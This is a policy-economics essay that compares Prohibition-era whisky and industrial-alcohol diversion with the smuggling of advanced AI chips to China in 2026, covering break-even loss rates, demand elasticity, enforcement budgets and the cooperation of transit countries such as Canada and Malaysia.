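The table converts yuan at seven to the dollar, the rate in the Reuters report. It counts only the American price as a cost, leaving out front companies, repacking and freight, so smugglers can absorb fewer losses than it shows. The November prices are stallholders' asking prices, and buyers may have paid less. Even so, the price gap between the two countries had reached the fivefold ratio that the Wickersham Commission's remark implies, less than a year after it barely covered freight.

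### Bribes, prison and middlemen

The simple formula treats a seizure as the loss of some goods and nothing more. Becker, Murphy and Grossman (2006), in *The Market for Illegal Goods*, an economic study of drug prohibition, added the missing costs. They wrote the expected cost of each unit that reaches the market as

u = (c + A + pF) / (1 − p)

where p is the probability of capture, A is what the smuggler spends per unit on avoiding capture, and F is the punishment per unit, expressed in money. A covers bribes, false papers and clumsy routes. F covers fines, prison and, for a rum-runner, the boat. Setting this cost equal to the price P and solving for p gives a fuller version of the formula:

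break-even loss rate = (P − c − A) / (P + F)

If A and F are zero, the break-even rate reduces to 1 − c/P, which is 51% for the deal that turned $50 million into $103 million. If, for illustration, the dealer also spent $10 million on concealment and would have paid another $103 million to avoid the punishment for being caught, the rate would fall to 21%.

Liquor organisations kept F low by treating fines and prison terms as a business expense. That would be much harder for an executive of a server company, who risks a long prison term and the loss of a career, so fewer people should be willing to smuggle chips than whisky at the same markup.

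Middlemen also complicate the calculation because they split the markup. If a server passes through three firms on its way to China and each adds the same percentage, a fivefold markup is about 71% per firm, and each firm can lose about 42% of what it handles and still break even. If the losses all fall at one point, such as an airport where customs officers start opening crates, the firm that owns the goods there will give up long before losses reach 80%, unless the others agree to pay it more. Some of the deals on Epoch AI's list may show the margin of only one such firm.

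Seizure rates also don't measure what happens when investigators catch a repeat offender and uncover his earlier deals. Suppose each shipment carries a 5% chance that investigators notice something. A smuggler with a decent markup wouldn't worry about losing 5% of his goods. But after twenty shipments, there is a 64% chance that investigators have noticed at least one, and they could then find the invoices for the other nineteen.

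Such evidence usually comes too late to recover the goods, so the share of chips that fail to arrive must be much smaller than Epoch AI's central detection rate of 25%. Prosecutions reduce leakage mainly by frightening people and closing supply channels, so their effect depends more on A and F than on seizures.

Replacing lost goods is also harder for a chip smuggler. An organisation that lost four of every five boatloads of whisky had to buy five times as much as it delivered, and Canadian distilleries were willing to sell it that much. A chip smuggler with the same losses would have to place five times as many orders with suppliers that check their customers, and each order is another chance for somebody to ask questions.

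### Why a crackdown can bring in more money

In the basic model that Becker and colleagues use, many suppliers compete and each unit costs the same to supply. Competition pushes the price down to the expected cost, u. More enforcement raises that cost, the price rises by the same amount, and buyers buy less. How much less depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage change in the quantity bought for each 1% rise in price. For small changes,

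percentage change in spending = (1 + elasticity) × percentage change in cost

Demand is inelastic, with an elasticity between 0 and −1, when buyers cut back by a smaller percentage than the price rises. Becker and colleagues put the elasticity of demand for illegal drugs at about −0.5. If enforcement raises the cost of supplying drugs by 10%, users buy 5% less but spend about 5% more. Since competing suppliers make no profit on average, all of the extra money goes into smuggling, concealment and the cost of getting caught. Smugglers who aren't caught earn more than before, because the higher price compensates for a punishment they avoided.

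If smuggling were fully competitive, a price five times the cost of the liquor would leave no spare profit, because losses, bribes and punishment would use up the other four-fifths. The Wickersham Commission thought the fivefold price left smugglers enough profit to absorb the losses from enforcement. Its description of an "exceedingly profitable" business suggests that competition was far from complete, at least among the big organisations. Some of the 2026 rise in chip prices is probably also profit for dealers who already had stock when supply tightened.

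Becker and colleagues argue that when demand is inelastic, a government should not enforce a prohibition unless the good does more harm than it is worth to its users. Otherwise, even free enforcement would be a mistake, because society would spend more to get less. That conclusion does not apply to chips, because Washington believes that advanced chips in Chinese military hands do more harm than good. Most of the extra spending also comes from Chinese companies, and an American official may be glad to see a rival pay $3 million for a $550,000 server. For Washington, the drawback of inelastic demand is that smugglers have more money for bribes and front companies.

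The model also includes costs that fall on the buyer, which add to the full price. These were small during Prohibition. Chinese buyers of smuggled servers go without Nvidia's support, and, according to The Standard, many technology companies avoid putting the hardware on their books for fear of American sanctions.

### Do Chinese buyers cut back when prices rise?

Measuring elasticity requires prices and quantities from a period when supply changes but demand does not. The H20 ban of 2025 does not meet these conditions. Before the ban, banned chips were so abundant that Chinese customers could get access to them more cheaply than Americans could, according to GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China*, which cites a Financial Times report. During the ban, B200 racks sold at a 50% premium. After it ended in July, demand on the grey market seemed to fall, and Epoch AI could not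 tell whether demand recovered when H20 sales failed to resume.

The premium on smuggled chips, and probably the volume of sales, rose during the ban and eased afterwards. Price and volume move together like this when demand changes, and here buyers who had lost a lawful chip turned to smuggled ones. So some buyers regard a weaker lawful chip as a substitute for a smuggled Blackwell, but the episode does not show how they would respond to a higher price alone.

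The spring of 2026 offers a better test, because supply clearly shrank. Industry sources told Reuters that the black market dried up after the March prosecution in the Super Micro case, and Tom's Hardware reports that investigations in Taiwan and Malaysia closed other routes. But demand also rose. The Standard cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that Chinese models' share of the world's AI usage, measured in tokens (the units of text that models process), rose from 5% to 32% in the year to March 2026. Chinese customs were also blocking legal H200 shipments, which left buyers with fewer alternatives.

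When the price of smuggled chips rises, total spending on them also rises unless sales fall enough to offset the increase. The price of a B300 server doubled between late 2025 and June 2026, so sales would have had to halve to keep spending level. By November the price was about 5.6 times the late-2025 level, which would have required an 82% fall. If the price elasticity of demand were −0.5, as for drugs, sales would have fallen by only 58%, and buyers would be spending 2.4 times as much as before. No estimate of the quantity smuggled in 2026 is available to check this.

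Demand for AI computing as a whole seems to be inelastic, at least in the short run, because buyers who did not pay for a B300 turned to substitutes when they could not easily wait or do without. Servers with A100s, a chip that Nvidia launched in 2020, went from about 200,000 yuan to as much as 600,000 between late 2025 and June 2026. A Blackwell workstation card more than doubled in price, from 50,000 yuan to as much as 130,000, and companies modified gaming processors to run AI models.

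Demand for any particular smuggled chip is probably more elastic. Some companies that could no longer afford a B300 looked into renting one, at up to 190,000 yuan a month. Others may turn to Huawei's Ascend 950PR, although Huawei cannot yet make enough of them and its software is well behind Nvidia's. As Chinese chips improve, buyers should become less willing to pay five times the American price for a smuggled Nvidia chip.

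The November 2026 rule on remote access, by contrast, is likely to raise the break-even loss rate. *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) summarises accounts given to CNBC that, since the rule took effect, sellers have offered thousands of B300s meant for data centres serving Chinese customers. Data centres in Asia have been trying to rent their spare capacity to Americans, and rental prices have dipped. Chinese firms that can no longer rent abroad have more reason to buy smuggled servers, which may also be getting cheaper outside China. Nvidia has reportedly stopped shipping servers to four countries in Southeast Asia, which should make new supplies harder to divert but doesn't affect the machines already there.

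### Agents and budgets

The government spent more on Prohibition almost every year without making good whisky scarce. Congress gave the federal prohibition service $7.1 million for the fiscal year 1921, its first full year, and $15 million for 1930. About a tenth of this money went to narcotics work. The enforcement staff grew from 1,372 to 2,836 over the same period. The service shared the border with customs patrols, an immigration patrol of about 1,000 and a Coast Guard of 12,100 officers and men, but these older services did not readily work with it.

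The new agents were poorly paid, and turnover in the enforcement staff averaged almost 40% a year from 1920 to 1930. The service did not train even its key men until 1927. By June 1930 it had made 17,972 appointments and dismissed 1,604 people for causes including bribery, extortion and theft. The Detroit customs graft scheme of 1928 was worth $2 million, more than 950 times a customs border patrolman's annual salary of $2,100.

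The Wickersham Commission judged enforcement by the price of liquor, which it called a fair index. Pressure from agents sometimes raised local prices for a while, but good whisky was available almost everywhere at "prices not extravagant for persons of means". The commission concluded that enforcement was not reaching the sources of supply. Judged by price, chip enforcement in 2026 has done better than Prohibition ever did, even allowing for the growth in Chinese demand.

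The Bureau of Industry and Security has less money than the prohibition service had. Its budget for the 2024 fiscal year was about $191 million, which had to cover licensing as well as enforcement. The prohibition service's 1930 budget was about $250 million in 2024 prices, excluding narcotics work and the Coast Guard. Over two years, the buyer at the centre of the Super Micro case ordered servers worth about thirteen times the Bureau's annual budget. Shalev reports that the Commerce Department has also moved some export-control agents onto the security detail of its secretary, Howard Lutnick. The newsletter is the only available source for this, but losing even a few investigators would matter to an agency of this size.

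Much of the Bureau's advantage comes from being able to look at a few server makers that handle much of the trade in advanced chips. Prohibition agents had to deal with speakeasies, home stills and nearly nineteen thousand miles of border and coast, and closing any one of them barely affected supply.

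## When the neighbouring government acts

An American patrol had only a few minutes to catch a whisky boat crossing the Detroit River, while a Canadian customs officer could have kept it at the dock by refusing to clear it. Until 1930, however, Canadian law did not let officers refuse clearance merely because the whisky was going to Michigan. The US government spent years trying to get that law changed, and by the time it succeeded, smugglers already had other places to load.

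### Washington asks Ottawa for help

The United States and Canada signed a convention against smuggling on 6 June 1924. It dealt with ships that lied about where they were going. *Whisky Smuggling*, a newspaper report sent from Ottawa that month, described a fleet of small steamers that left Vancouver and Victoria with clearances for Mexico or Peru, waited off Portland, San Francisco or Los Angeles, and moved their cargoes onto motorboats. Under the convention, Canada would refuse clearance to any vessel without satisfactory evidence of its destination. In return, Canada could carry liquor through Alaska to its own goldfields.

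The convention did not block shippers who truthfully listed Detroit as their destination, and motorboats at Windsor still got clearance by falsely listing Cuba. American officials therefore wanted a simpler rule, under which Canada would refuse clearance to any cargo that American law barred from entry.

The United States needed more than two years to get a meeting with Canada. At that meeting, held in Ottawa in January 1929, the American delegates also asked Canada to stop distilleries from releasing liquor for export to the United States, as Potter recounts in *The Positions of Canada and the United States*. They argued that Britain, Norway and other countries already refused to clear such shipments to help one another. Potter reported that this was only partly accurate, and that the countries that did so had signed treaties that benefited each side. Canada was willing to let American officials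 work in its ports and gather information about cargoes, but it would go no further.

Money was one reason Canada was reluctant to stop the trade. A wire report in a New Zealand newspaper, the Evening Post's *Smuggled Liquor* (1929), valued the illicit shipments at $100 million a year. When Canada later gave the trade up, *Canadian-American Relations*, a dispatch from Vancouver, put the cost at $15 million in duty and $30 million in distillery business. Many Canadians also thought the American request for help was unfair. The American delegates left Ottawa with the impression that Canadians wanted the United States to try harder to enforce its own law before asking a neighbour for help. That view had some basis, since crews unloaded at Ecorse in front of the police.

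Potter thought Canada's refusal was defensible. He compared it to extradition, where the United States had often declined to hand over people whose offences did not seem very criminal to Americans. But he saw something illogical in Canada letting a cargo leave and then offering information to help another country seize it. The only remedy he saw was a treaty or a new Canadian law.

### Canada refuses clearance

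By February 1930 the Canadian government had a proposal to ban liquor exports to the United States, but a split in the cabinet killed it. According to the Evening Post's *Canada and Liquor* (1930), several leading churches were demanding the ban, while the revenue minister, William Euler, thought Canada should not help to enforce Prohibition in any way. Euler's customs officers would have had to enforce the ban. Time reported that he told the House of Commons he had crossed the Detroit River with rum-runners on a launch loaded with liquor.

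Five weeks later the government had reversed its position. The US State Department's *Papers relating to the foreign relations of the United States, 1930* (1930) contains the correspondence. On 22 March the prime minister, William Lyon Mackenzie King, sent the American legation a bill to amend the Export Act. Officials in charge of liquor in bond (stored under customs control) would have to refuse to release it if that would help bring it into a country that banned its import. Officials who issued clearances would have to refuse them on the same ground.

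In his note, King justified dealing with liquor before other smuggled goods on the grounds that exporting it "involves the use of governmental agencies". Canadian officers unlocked the warehouses and stamped the forms, so the government was taking part in the trade as well as tolerating it.

In Parliament, King argued that it was better to cooperate with the American government than to make things easy for criminals. His opponents said that Washington was threatening to line the border with ten thousand armed men, and that rum-running would continue anyway. The Press' *American Liquor Laws* (1930) reports that the Commons passed the bill by 173 votes to 11. The size of the majority suggests that most members needed little persuading. The Senate defeated a proposal to wait until the United States had signed a treaty in return, and the bill became law on 30 May. It is not clear what changed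 the cabinet's mind between February and March.

Canada got very little in exchange. In the same week as the Commons vote, the American Senate passed the steep tariff bill later known as Smoot-Hawley. Washington did offer a treaty that would have let Canada's provincial liquor boards ship liquor by rail across Maine, as Canadian officials had requested at the 1929 meeting, but the two sides then disagreed over its wording. The Canadians wanted it to describe smuggling "along the border", and B. Reath Riggs, the American chargé d'affaires in Ottawa, suspected that they chose this phrase to exclude smuggling through a third country. Washington asked them to remove it, though its stated worry was smuggling by air. At the end of October 1930, the government of Canada's new prime minister, R. B. Bennett, had still not given its views.

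The Canadian law took effect without a treaty. Ottawa telegraphed the order to Andrew Dalziel, the customs collector at Windsor, and he closed ten export docks along the river at once, according to Time. Exporters of liquor bound for other countries now had to post a double bond, which they would presumably lose if the liquor went to the United States. Smugglers hurried 5,000 cases across to Detroit before the expected shortage, a small quantity for a trade that had moved up to half a million cases in its busiest months. People in Buffalo, another border city, predicted smugglers would switch to speedboats too small to need clearance papers.

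Production at Canadian distilleries fell 45% afterwards, from 16.8 million proof gallons in the year to March 1930 to 9.3 million in the year to March 1931, according to Statistics Canada. It had been level the year before, and by the year to March 1933 it was down to 4.3 million. The ban must have contributed to the fall, and the Depression did too. Distillers also age whisky for years, so they could cut production while they sold from stock, and these figures do not measure how much Canadian whisky Americans were drinking.

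The ban survived a repeal attempt in February 1933, after American voters had elected a president who opposed Prohibition. Supporters of repeal, including two of Bennett's own ministers, promised jobs and millions in revenue. Bennett opposed them on grounds of international law and of what neighbours owe each other, and the Commons rejected repeal 100 to 44, according to *Canadian Liquor*, a newspaper report from Ottawa.

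### The whisky goes to the islands

American officials did not expect the Canadian law to end the smuggling. Even before the bill passed, the Treasury planned to move its seagoing Coast Guard craft from the Great Lakes to the North Atlantic. Canadian exporters could still legally clear liquor for St Pierre and the Bahamas, so officials expected smugglers to set up there and ship it on to the United States, according to the Nelson Evening Mail's *Liquor Clearance* (1930).

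St Pierre, a French fishing colony off Newfoundland, had been in the business for eight years. France had restricted its colonies' imports after the First World War and lifted the restriction on liquor there in April 1922. Cargoes arrived within months. Hansard's *Spirits Exports*, an answer to a British member of Parliament, records that 118,880 proof gallons of British and Irish spirits were sent to the islands in 1922, 499,797 in 1923 and 409,966 in 1924. St Pierre accounted for almost four-fifths of the 1923 growth in exports to the foreign markets the member had asked about.

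Canadian whisky followed. A distiller could ship it legally to St Pierre, where an official stamped the papers to show that it had landed. It could then go anywhere. By 1930 a company connected with the Canadian distiller Seagram handled about 40% of the islands' whisky, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *This Tiny French Archipelago Became America's Alcohol Warehouse During Prohibition*.

Canada's declared whisky exports to St Pierre had already nearly quadrupled before the 1930 law existed, an increase the Wickersham Commission noted. Earlier pressures explain this growth better than the law does. Liquor for St Pierre escaped the Canadian export duty, the 1924 convention made false clearances riskier, and Canada's Maritime provinces closed many of their export warehouses in 1923 and 1924. The 1930 law therefore pushed smugglers towards a route already in use.

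Some Detroit smugglers evidently turned to the Atlantic route after 1930. In March 1932 nearly a dozen leaders of the liquor trade from New York, New England and Detroit met for two days at a hotel in Halifax, Nova Scotia, to plan the coming season. *"Bootleg" Conference*, a newspaper report, says that one of their main aims was to bargain for lower prices, and it mentions the prices of whisky, wine and brandy held at St Pierre. Before 1930, buyers from Detroit would have had little reason to discuss stocks on an Atlantic island. The report doesn't say how much they bought, so it can't show how much of the smuggling moved.

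There were other depots to the south, in the Bahamas, British Honduras (now Belize) and Mexico, but much of the liquor smuggled from them had come from elsewhere. Francis's *Rum Row* lists the Bahamas, Cuba, British Honduras and Bermuda as conduits for liquor from Britain and Canada. British colonial figures in Hansard's *Bahamas Spirits Imports* show how quickly the trade grew.

| Imports into the Bahamas | 1912 | 1924 |
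|---|---|---|
| Whisky, in dozens of quart bottles | 1,612 | 176,000 |
| Whisky, in gallons | 609 | 65,000 |
| Gin and similar spirits, in gallons | 18,981 | 99,000 |
| Rum, in gallons | 24,011 | 83,000 |

Bottled whisky alone rose from about 19,000 bottles to 2.1 million, and much of it was Scotch. The rum did come from the Caribbean. Jamaica sent the Bahamas between 55,000 and 59,000 gallons a year in the mid-1920s, according to Hansard (1926), which was roughly 70% of the rum the colony imported. On the Pacific coast, ships cleared for Mexico were often going to California.

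A depot such as Newfoundland, then separate from Canada, had much less reason than Canada to help Washington. It let liquor pass through its warehouses and did not check where it went. In 1932 a justice official there calculated that requiring proof of landing would end the offshore trade and cost the treasury about $20,000 a year. Even that small sum mattered to a government close to bankruptcy. London was urging Newfoundland to help the Americans, but Newfoundland had few officers to send after smugglers in any case.

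The move to the sea made smuggling more expensive. A runner at Windsor needed a fast boat and a lookout, while the St Pierre trade needed ocean-going ships, crews, and small craft to meet them off the coast. The added expense probably drove out people like the three workers from Ecorse who had started with a rowing boat. The trade stayed profitable for the large organisations that remained, which could afford to lose most of their boatloads.

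### American law follows the chip

Washington had no legal authority over a case of Canadian whisky until the boat crossed the middle of the river, but it claims authority over an advanced AI chip wherever the chip is. Under its foreign direct product rules, American export law covers goods made abroad if the makers relied on certain American technology, software or equipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security can therefore set conditions on an Nvidia chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan, even when a Malaysian company sells it to a Singaporean one. The bureau's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) extended these rules to more goods made outside the United States, according to the law firm Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024).

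The rule of November 2026 uses this authority to require licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the Bureau of Industry and Security describes as having a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The requirement covers chips sent from other foreign countries as well as from the United States. It also covers transfers within each of the five countries, so a company in Kuala Lumpur may need American permission to sell a server to another company in the city. Data centres, foundries and exporters must also check whether a customer has direct or indirect Chinese owners to comply with the rule's remote access provisions.

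The exemption for American buyers also covers subsidiaries of American companies if they meet reporting requirements. This makes sense for Google or Microsoft, but a front company could exploit it. The one in the Tampa case was a Florida property firm. A similar firm could order servers for delivery in Malaysia and count as American on paper, and the Bureau would have to notice the problem in the reports.

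The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the list after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Nobody had a comparable power in the 1920s. The United States would have needed the agreement of Canada or France to keep Canadian whisky out of St Pierre. In 1930 Canada seemed reluctant even to let a treaty mention smuggling through third countries.

The Bureau also says it will watch for governments that "tolerate evasion". The possible consequences it lists include import restrictions, more licence requirements, a lower standing for the country in the American export system, and bans on exports to particular companies. American officials in 1929 had far fewer threats to use, and they could not easily punish a neighbour as large as Canada.

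Enforcing such a rule abroad still depends on the local government. American inspectors can ask to see a warehouse, as they did in the Super Micro case, but they cannot raid it, arrest anyone there or make local customs officers open a crate. The Bureau can cut off future supplies to a Malaysian trader who ignores the licence requirement, but he can start another company.

### What Asian governments have done

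Malaysia has done a good deal in public, mostly in response to American pressure. It has required permits for exports of advanced American chips since July 2025. On 18 November 2026, two days after the United States announced its rule, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that data-centre operators should comply with it. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion in investment as a data-centre hub since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). On 19 November, Alhadjri and Zain (2026) reported in *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* that customs and other enforcement agencies would help review shipments.

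Washington had also put Megaspeed and six related companies on its trade blacklist in November. According to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026), Malaysia ordered the operators of its 117 approved data-centre projects not to host these seven firms, lease capacity to them or do business with them. The order will be easy to check but also easy to avoid, because a firm outside the seven could buy on Megaspeed's behalf.

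On 1 December Johari told Parliament that his officials could not enforce the American rules properly because they did not know who was importing the chips. "Give us a list," he had asked the Americans. He wants to record shipments in a public registry and check that the chips stay where they are supposed to be. Malaysia is offering to enforce the rules but lacks the information, the reverse of Canada in 1929, which had information about cargoes and offered it in place of enforcement. The Bureau should soon have much of what Johari wants, because exporters now have to apply for a licence for most Malaysian buyers. It may not share this information, however, since exporters regard customer lists as commercial secrets.

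On the same day, the prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, set out the limits of Malaysia's cooperation. He would accept an American condition that chips made in Malaysia by American companies be exported only to the United States, but not one that stopped companies from China or elsewhere from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. Both statements concern chips made in Malaysia, while the November rule covers chips entering the country, so he did not reject the rule itself.

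Anwar was open about his economic motives. *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes him as saying that Malaysia has "no other choice" if it wants to advance its semiconductor and electronics industries. He also mentioned a $15 billion Google project. The News International puts Malaysia's semiconductor trade with the United States at 233 billion ringgit.

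Singapore reacted more cautiously. Its digital and trade ministries said on 17 November that they were studying the American measure, according to AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026). Singapore had already arrested three people in 2025 over the suspected diversion of servers.

Taiwan has gone further than Malaysia by bringing the Keelung prosecution. It also has more power over the supply, since most of the chips are made there.

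Thailand has so far mainly provided addresses, as in the failed orders that Zheng and his partners allegedly placed. At least one of the seven blacklisted firms is there. The American rule also affects Thailand because Chinese companies train their models in data centres there and in Malaysia, as The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) noted when the rule came out.

### Have the chip routes moved?

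The five-country rule is too recent for its effects to appear in trade records, and the signs so far are indirect. Malaysia's own permit requirement has been in force longer, but it did not deter every smuggler. Fifteen months after it began, customs officers at Kuala Lumpur airport found the 30 servers labelled as electronic components. We cannot tell from one seizure whether traffic through Malaysia had fallen, since officers may have been searching more thoroughly.

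The list leaves smugglers obvious alternatives. It omits Vietnam and India, two of the three countries where C4ADS found restricted chips leaving for China. It also omits Japan, where prosecutors say the Super Micro defendants looked for a substitute buyer. Brazil is on the list, although none of the American or Taiwanese prosecutions described so far involved a route through it. Either the Bureau has unpublished evidence, or it is trying to close a route before smugglers use it.

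Whisky diverted from the Detroit River had to go by sea, whereas a chip smuggler can fly a server from Hanoi for about the same price as from Kuala Lumpur. But the smuggler also needs a buyer who can plausibly order hundreds of servers. Such an order attracts less suspicion in a country with dozens of new data centres than in one with few, and data centres take years to build. The need for a plausible buyer should slow the move to a new country more than freight costs do.

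### Malaysia is more like St Pierre than Windsor

Canada could act on whisky at its source. The distilleries were in Canada and held Canadian licences, and government officers controlled the bonded warehouses, so one law covered both the distilleries and the docks. Malaysia does not make Nvidia's chips and controls only one stop on their route. If it closed its border to them, TSMC would make just as many, and the same brokers could send them through another country. In that respect Malaysia resembles St Pierre, which resold other countries' spirits, although Malaysia's own data centres can also use the chips.

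A ban by a transit country can therefore stop at most the smuggling that passes through that country, and some of that will move elsewhere. Suppose Malaysia passed on 27% of all smuggled computing power, the share its trade gap would represent if the whole gap were smuggled AI servers. If Malaysia had stopped all of this traffic and smugglers had moved half of it to other countries, leakage would have fallen by about 14%. That reduction would be worthwhile but would not change China's position much.

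Malaysia may do more than this arithmetic implies. Canada gave up a profitable export to help Washington and got almost nothing back, whereas Malaysia protects a lawful industry by helping, since its data centres need American chips and could lose access to them if the country became known for diversion. St Pierre and Newfoundland had no lawful whisky business that depended on America's goodwill. The risk of losing supply gives Malaysia a reason to keep enforcing after public attention fades, and the same risk applies to any country that smugglers choose next.

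Malaysia's interest is in satisfying Washington, which is easier than stopping smugglers. Ordering data centres to avoid seven named companies satisfies Washington and takes little work. Opening crates that an importer has described correctly, or visiting data centres to count the machines, takes far more work and may embarrass an investor. Canada's law could be simple because the whisky was openly on its way to Detroit, and an officer only had to refuse a form. A Malaysian officer has to work out which of many lawful-looking shipments are going to China.

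A ban by a depot country is more useful for chips than it was for whisky, because Washington can also license the supply to the next country smugglers turn to. The American authorities could not have regulated the supply of whisky to St Pierre when rum-runners moved there from Windsor, but the Commerce Department could add Vietnam or India to its list at short notice. Each addition would burden honest buyers there and take up the time of the Bureau's small staff, so the department could not keep adding countries indefinitely.

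Taiwan's monthly export figures, which showed the surge of computer systems into Malaysia, would probably give the earliest public sign of a new route. A sudden rise in shipments to a country with few data centres would be hard to explain otherwise.

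## Industrial alcohol: licensed producers and false buyers

Besides smuggled whisky, bootleggers could get alcohol made in American plants under federal permit. Industrial alcohol stayed legal throughout Prohibition, and some of the firms that bought it passed it on to the liquor trade. This resembles the chip cases more closely than rum-running does, because the first sale was lawful and the buyer lied about what the goods were for.

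Manufacturers needed alcohol for products such as lacquer, perfume, hair tonic and antifreeze. Since 1906 a federal law had exempted this alcohol from the tax on spirits if the maker denatured it by adding something to make it undrinkable. According to The Mob Museum's *Alcohol as Medicine and Poison*, the method came from Europe, and by 1920 American plants were making tens of millions of gallons of denatured alcohol. Lawful production roughly tripled between 1906 and 1929, even though the ban had ended distilling for drink. The full title of the *National Prohibition Act* (1919) included both of Congress's aims, to prohibit intoxicating beverages and to "insure an ample supply of alcohol" for science and industry.

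### From the distillery to the factory

A company needed a basic permit to make industrial alcohol, and officials prescribed how it had to build the plant before they granted one. By 1930 fewer than thirty companies held these permits, and they ran about fifty plants, according to the Wickersham Commission. Lemann counts 49 plants belonging to 21 corporations on 30 June 1930. From 1928 the government also fixed the total quantity to be made each calendar year and allotted every plant a share. It set the total generously so that industry would not run short.

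Each plant had to keep all its outlets locked, and a government inspector called a storekeeper-gauger had to be present whenever it was running. But the newer plants worked too fast for the required tests, and few gaugers knew enough physics and chemistry to estimate the output. The commission concluded that the real safeguard was the honesty of a small number of carefully chosen producers, and it thought the large producers had recently deserved this trust.

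The next step was denaturing, which produced two grades. Anyone could buy "completely denatured" alcohol without a permit, because officials thought it too foul to drink. It would have ruined products such as perfume, so many manufacturers used "specially denatured" alcohol, with milder additives chosen for each trade. One formula for varnish and lacquer makers contained 100 gallons of grain alcohol, 10 of fusel oil or amyl alcohol and 2 of gasoline. Time reported that the government replaced the gasoline with 4 gallons of poisonous wood alcohol after bootleggers learned to "cook out" the milder additives.

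A manufacturer who wanted specially denatured alcohol needed a basic permit to be in the business and a second permit for each withdrawal. He also had to post a heavy bond. Once he had turned the alcohol into hair tonic, he could sell the tonic to anybody.

### Where the alcohol leaked

Large quantities of alcohol occasionally escaped from the distilleries, but the Wickersham Commission did not consider them a serious point of diversion. In the Senate Judiciary Committee hearings printed as *The National Prohibition Law* (1926), Lincoln Andrews, the Treasury official in charge of Prohibition enforcement, had placed the trouble later in the supply chain, from the special denaturing plants to the manufacturer "and on".

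Before Prohibition, distillers denatured their own alcohol. By 1926 there were also 30 separate plants that only denatured alcohol. Andrews saw no economic reason for them and called them "nothing more or less than bootlegging organizations". When his men began to supervise these plants closely in the Philadelphia district, output fell from 1.7 million gallons in January 1926 to 500,000 in February. Honest manufacturers were unlikely to cut their use of alcohol by 70% in a month, so most of the January output was probably going to bootleggers, though some customers may have ordered from another district instead.

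Liquor still reached Philadelphia despite the close supervision. According to the Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia, a grand jury found in 1928 that the city had received more than a million gallons of drinkable liquor in a few months, much of it made from denatured alcohol. Max Hoff, a boxing promoter who also ran several finance companies, had built his fortune on this trade.

Other bootleggers posed as manufacturers. Andrews's best-known example was a man who got a permit to make tobacco spray, withdrew the alcohol and only pretended to make the spray. Making perfume and toilet articles served as a cover in the same way. These firms needed some real sales to justify their existence, so they undersold honest competitors. They also kept excellent records, and Andrews told the senators that the bigger and cleverer bootleggers kept better books.

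A third method put another firm between the manufacturer and the bootlegger. A "cover house" bought finished products, such as hair tonic, from a manufacturer with a permit and resold them to an illegal plant that recovered the alcohol. The manufacturer's papers could be entirely accurate, since he had withdrawn alcohol, made tonic and sold it.

Prosecutors in Chicago alleged a similar scheme in February 1930. *Huge Liquor Ring Discovered Among Chicago Companies* (Star, Christchurch, 1930) reports that a grand jury indicted 31 corporations and 156 people on charges of diverting a million gallons a year for seven years. Agents had traced 4 million gallons. The alleged scheme relied on a chemist's formula for extracting the essential oils from hair tonic and perfume. The chemist's sudden wealth helped investigators understand why so many new perfume companies were opening. The charges followed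 a twelve-month investigation, so the alleged scheme had run for about six years before the investigation began.

### Why officials stopped at the first buyer

The National Prohibition Act did not apply to toilet preparations once a manufacturer had prepared them for the market. A drum of hair tonic was therefore not legally liquor, and its buyer needed no permit. Lemann writes that officials doubted whether they could examine the buyer's records, or require reports from him, to trace the tonic. He thought Congress could remove the doubt with a new law.

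The Wickersham Commission was less hopeful. It said the government could trace goods past the permit holder before anyone had broken the law only by limiting how much business each user did and making inspections that American businessmen would find intrusive. But without those measures, nobody could be sure that large diversions would stop.

Officials also struggled to get rid of a first buyer they distrusted. In 1926 Andrews refused to renew 340 permits, and a federal appeals court then held that the law did not provide for annual review. He could still revoke a permit, but only with evidence that would stand up in court, and a bootlegger with perfect books was unlikely to leave any. Senator James Reed of Missouri objected that a manufacturer might invest millions in reliance on a permit, obey every rule and then lose his business because an official refused to renew it. Reed pointed out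 that the enforcement service had already lost 875 men over misconduct. Andrews conceded that it would not be safe to give such men that power without a full court trial.

Means (1926), in *To Amend the National Prohibition Law*, recommended a compromise to the Senate under which permits would expire every year and a court could review each refusal. He wrote that lawmakers had not expected denatured alcohol to become a source of drink, but that this use was now "common". The Treasury tried to impose annual permits by regulation instead, and ordered the old ones to expire at the end of 1928. Three firms sued. In May 1930 Justice Brandeis wrote for the Supreme Court that officials could end an existing permit only through the revocation procedure in the Act. The Court did not decide whether they could limit new applicants' permits to a year.

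### How much leaked, and why it fell

The Wickersham Commission said the diversion peaked in 1926 but gave no quantity for that year. For the year to June 1930, the Director of Prohibition put it at 9 million proof gallons and an unnamed statistician put it at 15 million. If the official estimate of the stills' output and the total of declared Canadian exports are right, diverted alcohol made up between 12% and 19% of illicit spirits, which would make it a larger source than Canadian whisky.

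The commission called such estimates "largely conjectural". The estimators compared the amount of alcohol firms had withdrawn under the formulas most open to abuse with what honest firms presumably needed. They also tested samples of seized liquor to see how much had come from denatured alcohol, but they didn't account for the size of each seizure, so a few bottles could count as much as a truckload. The estimates also missed several kinds of leakage that prosecutors had been finding since 1920. Still, the commission took both figures as a sign that far too much was getting out.

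It gave two reasons for the fall since 1926. Officials had written better regulations, organised the permit system properly and kept politicians out of it. Bootleggers had also found cheaper ways to distil their own alcohol, so they needed less from other sources.

Both changes happened in the same few years, and the commission did not say which mattered more. The number of independent denaturing plants fell from about 30 in 1926 to seven in 1930, two of which used all their output themselves. *Time* reported that 3,430 of the 3,864 stills that agents seized in the northeastern states in 1929 ran on corn sugar. *Time*'s figures came from James Doran, the Prohibition commissioner, who was arguing that industrial alcohol was no longer the main problem. He had an interest in that conclusion because he had headed the division that dealt with industrial alcohol. The Senate Select Committee's *Investigation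 of the Bureau of Internal Revenue* (1925) lists him in that post.

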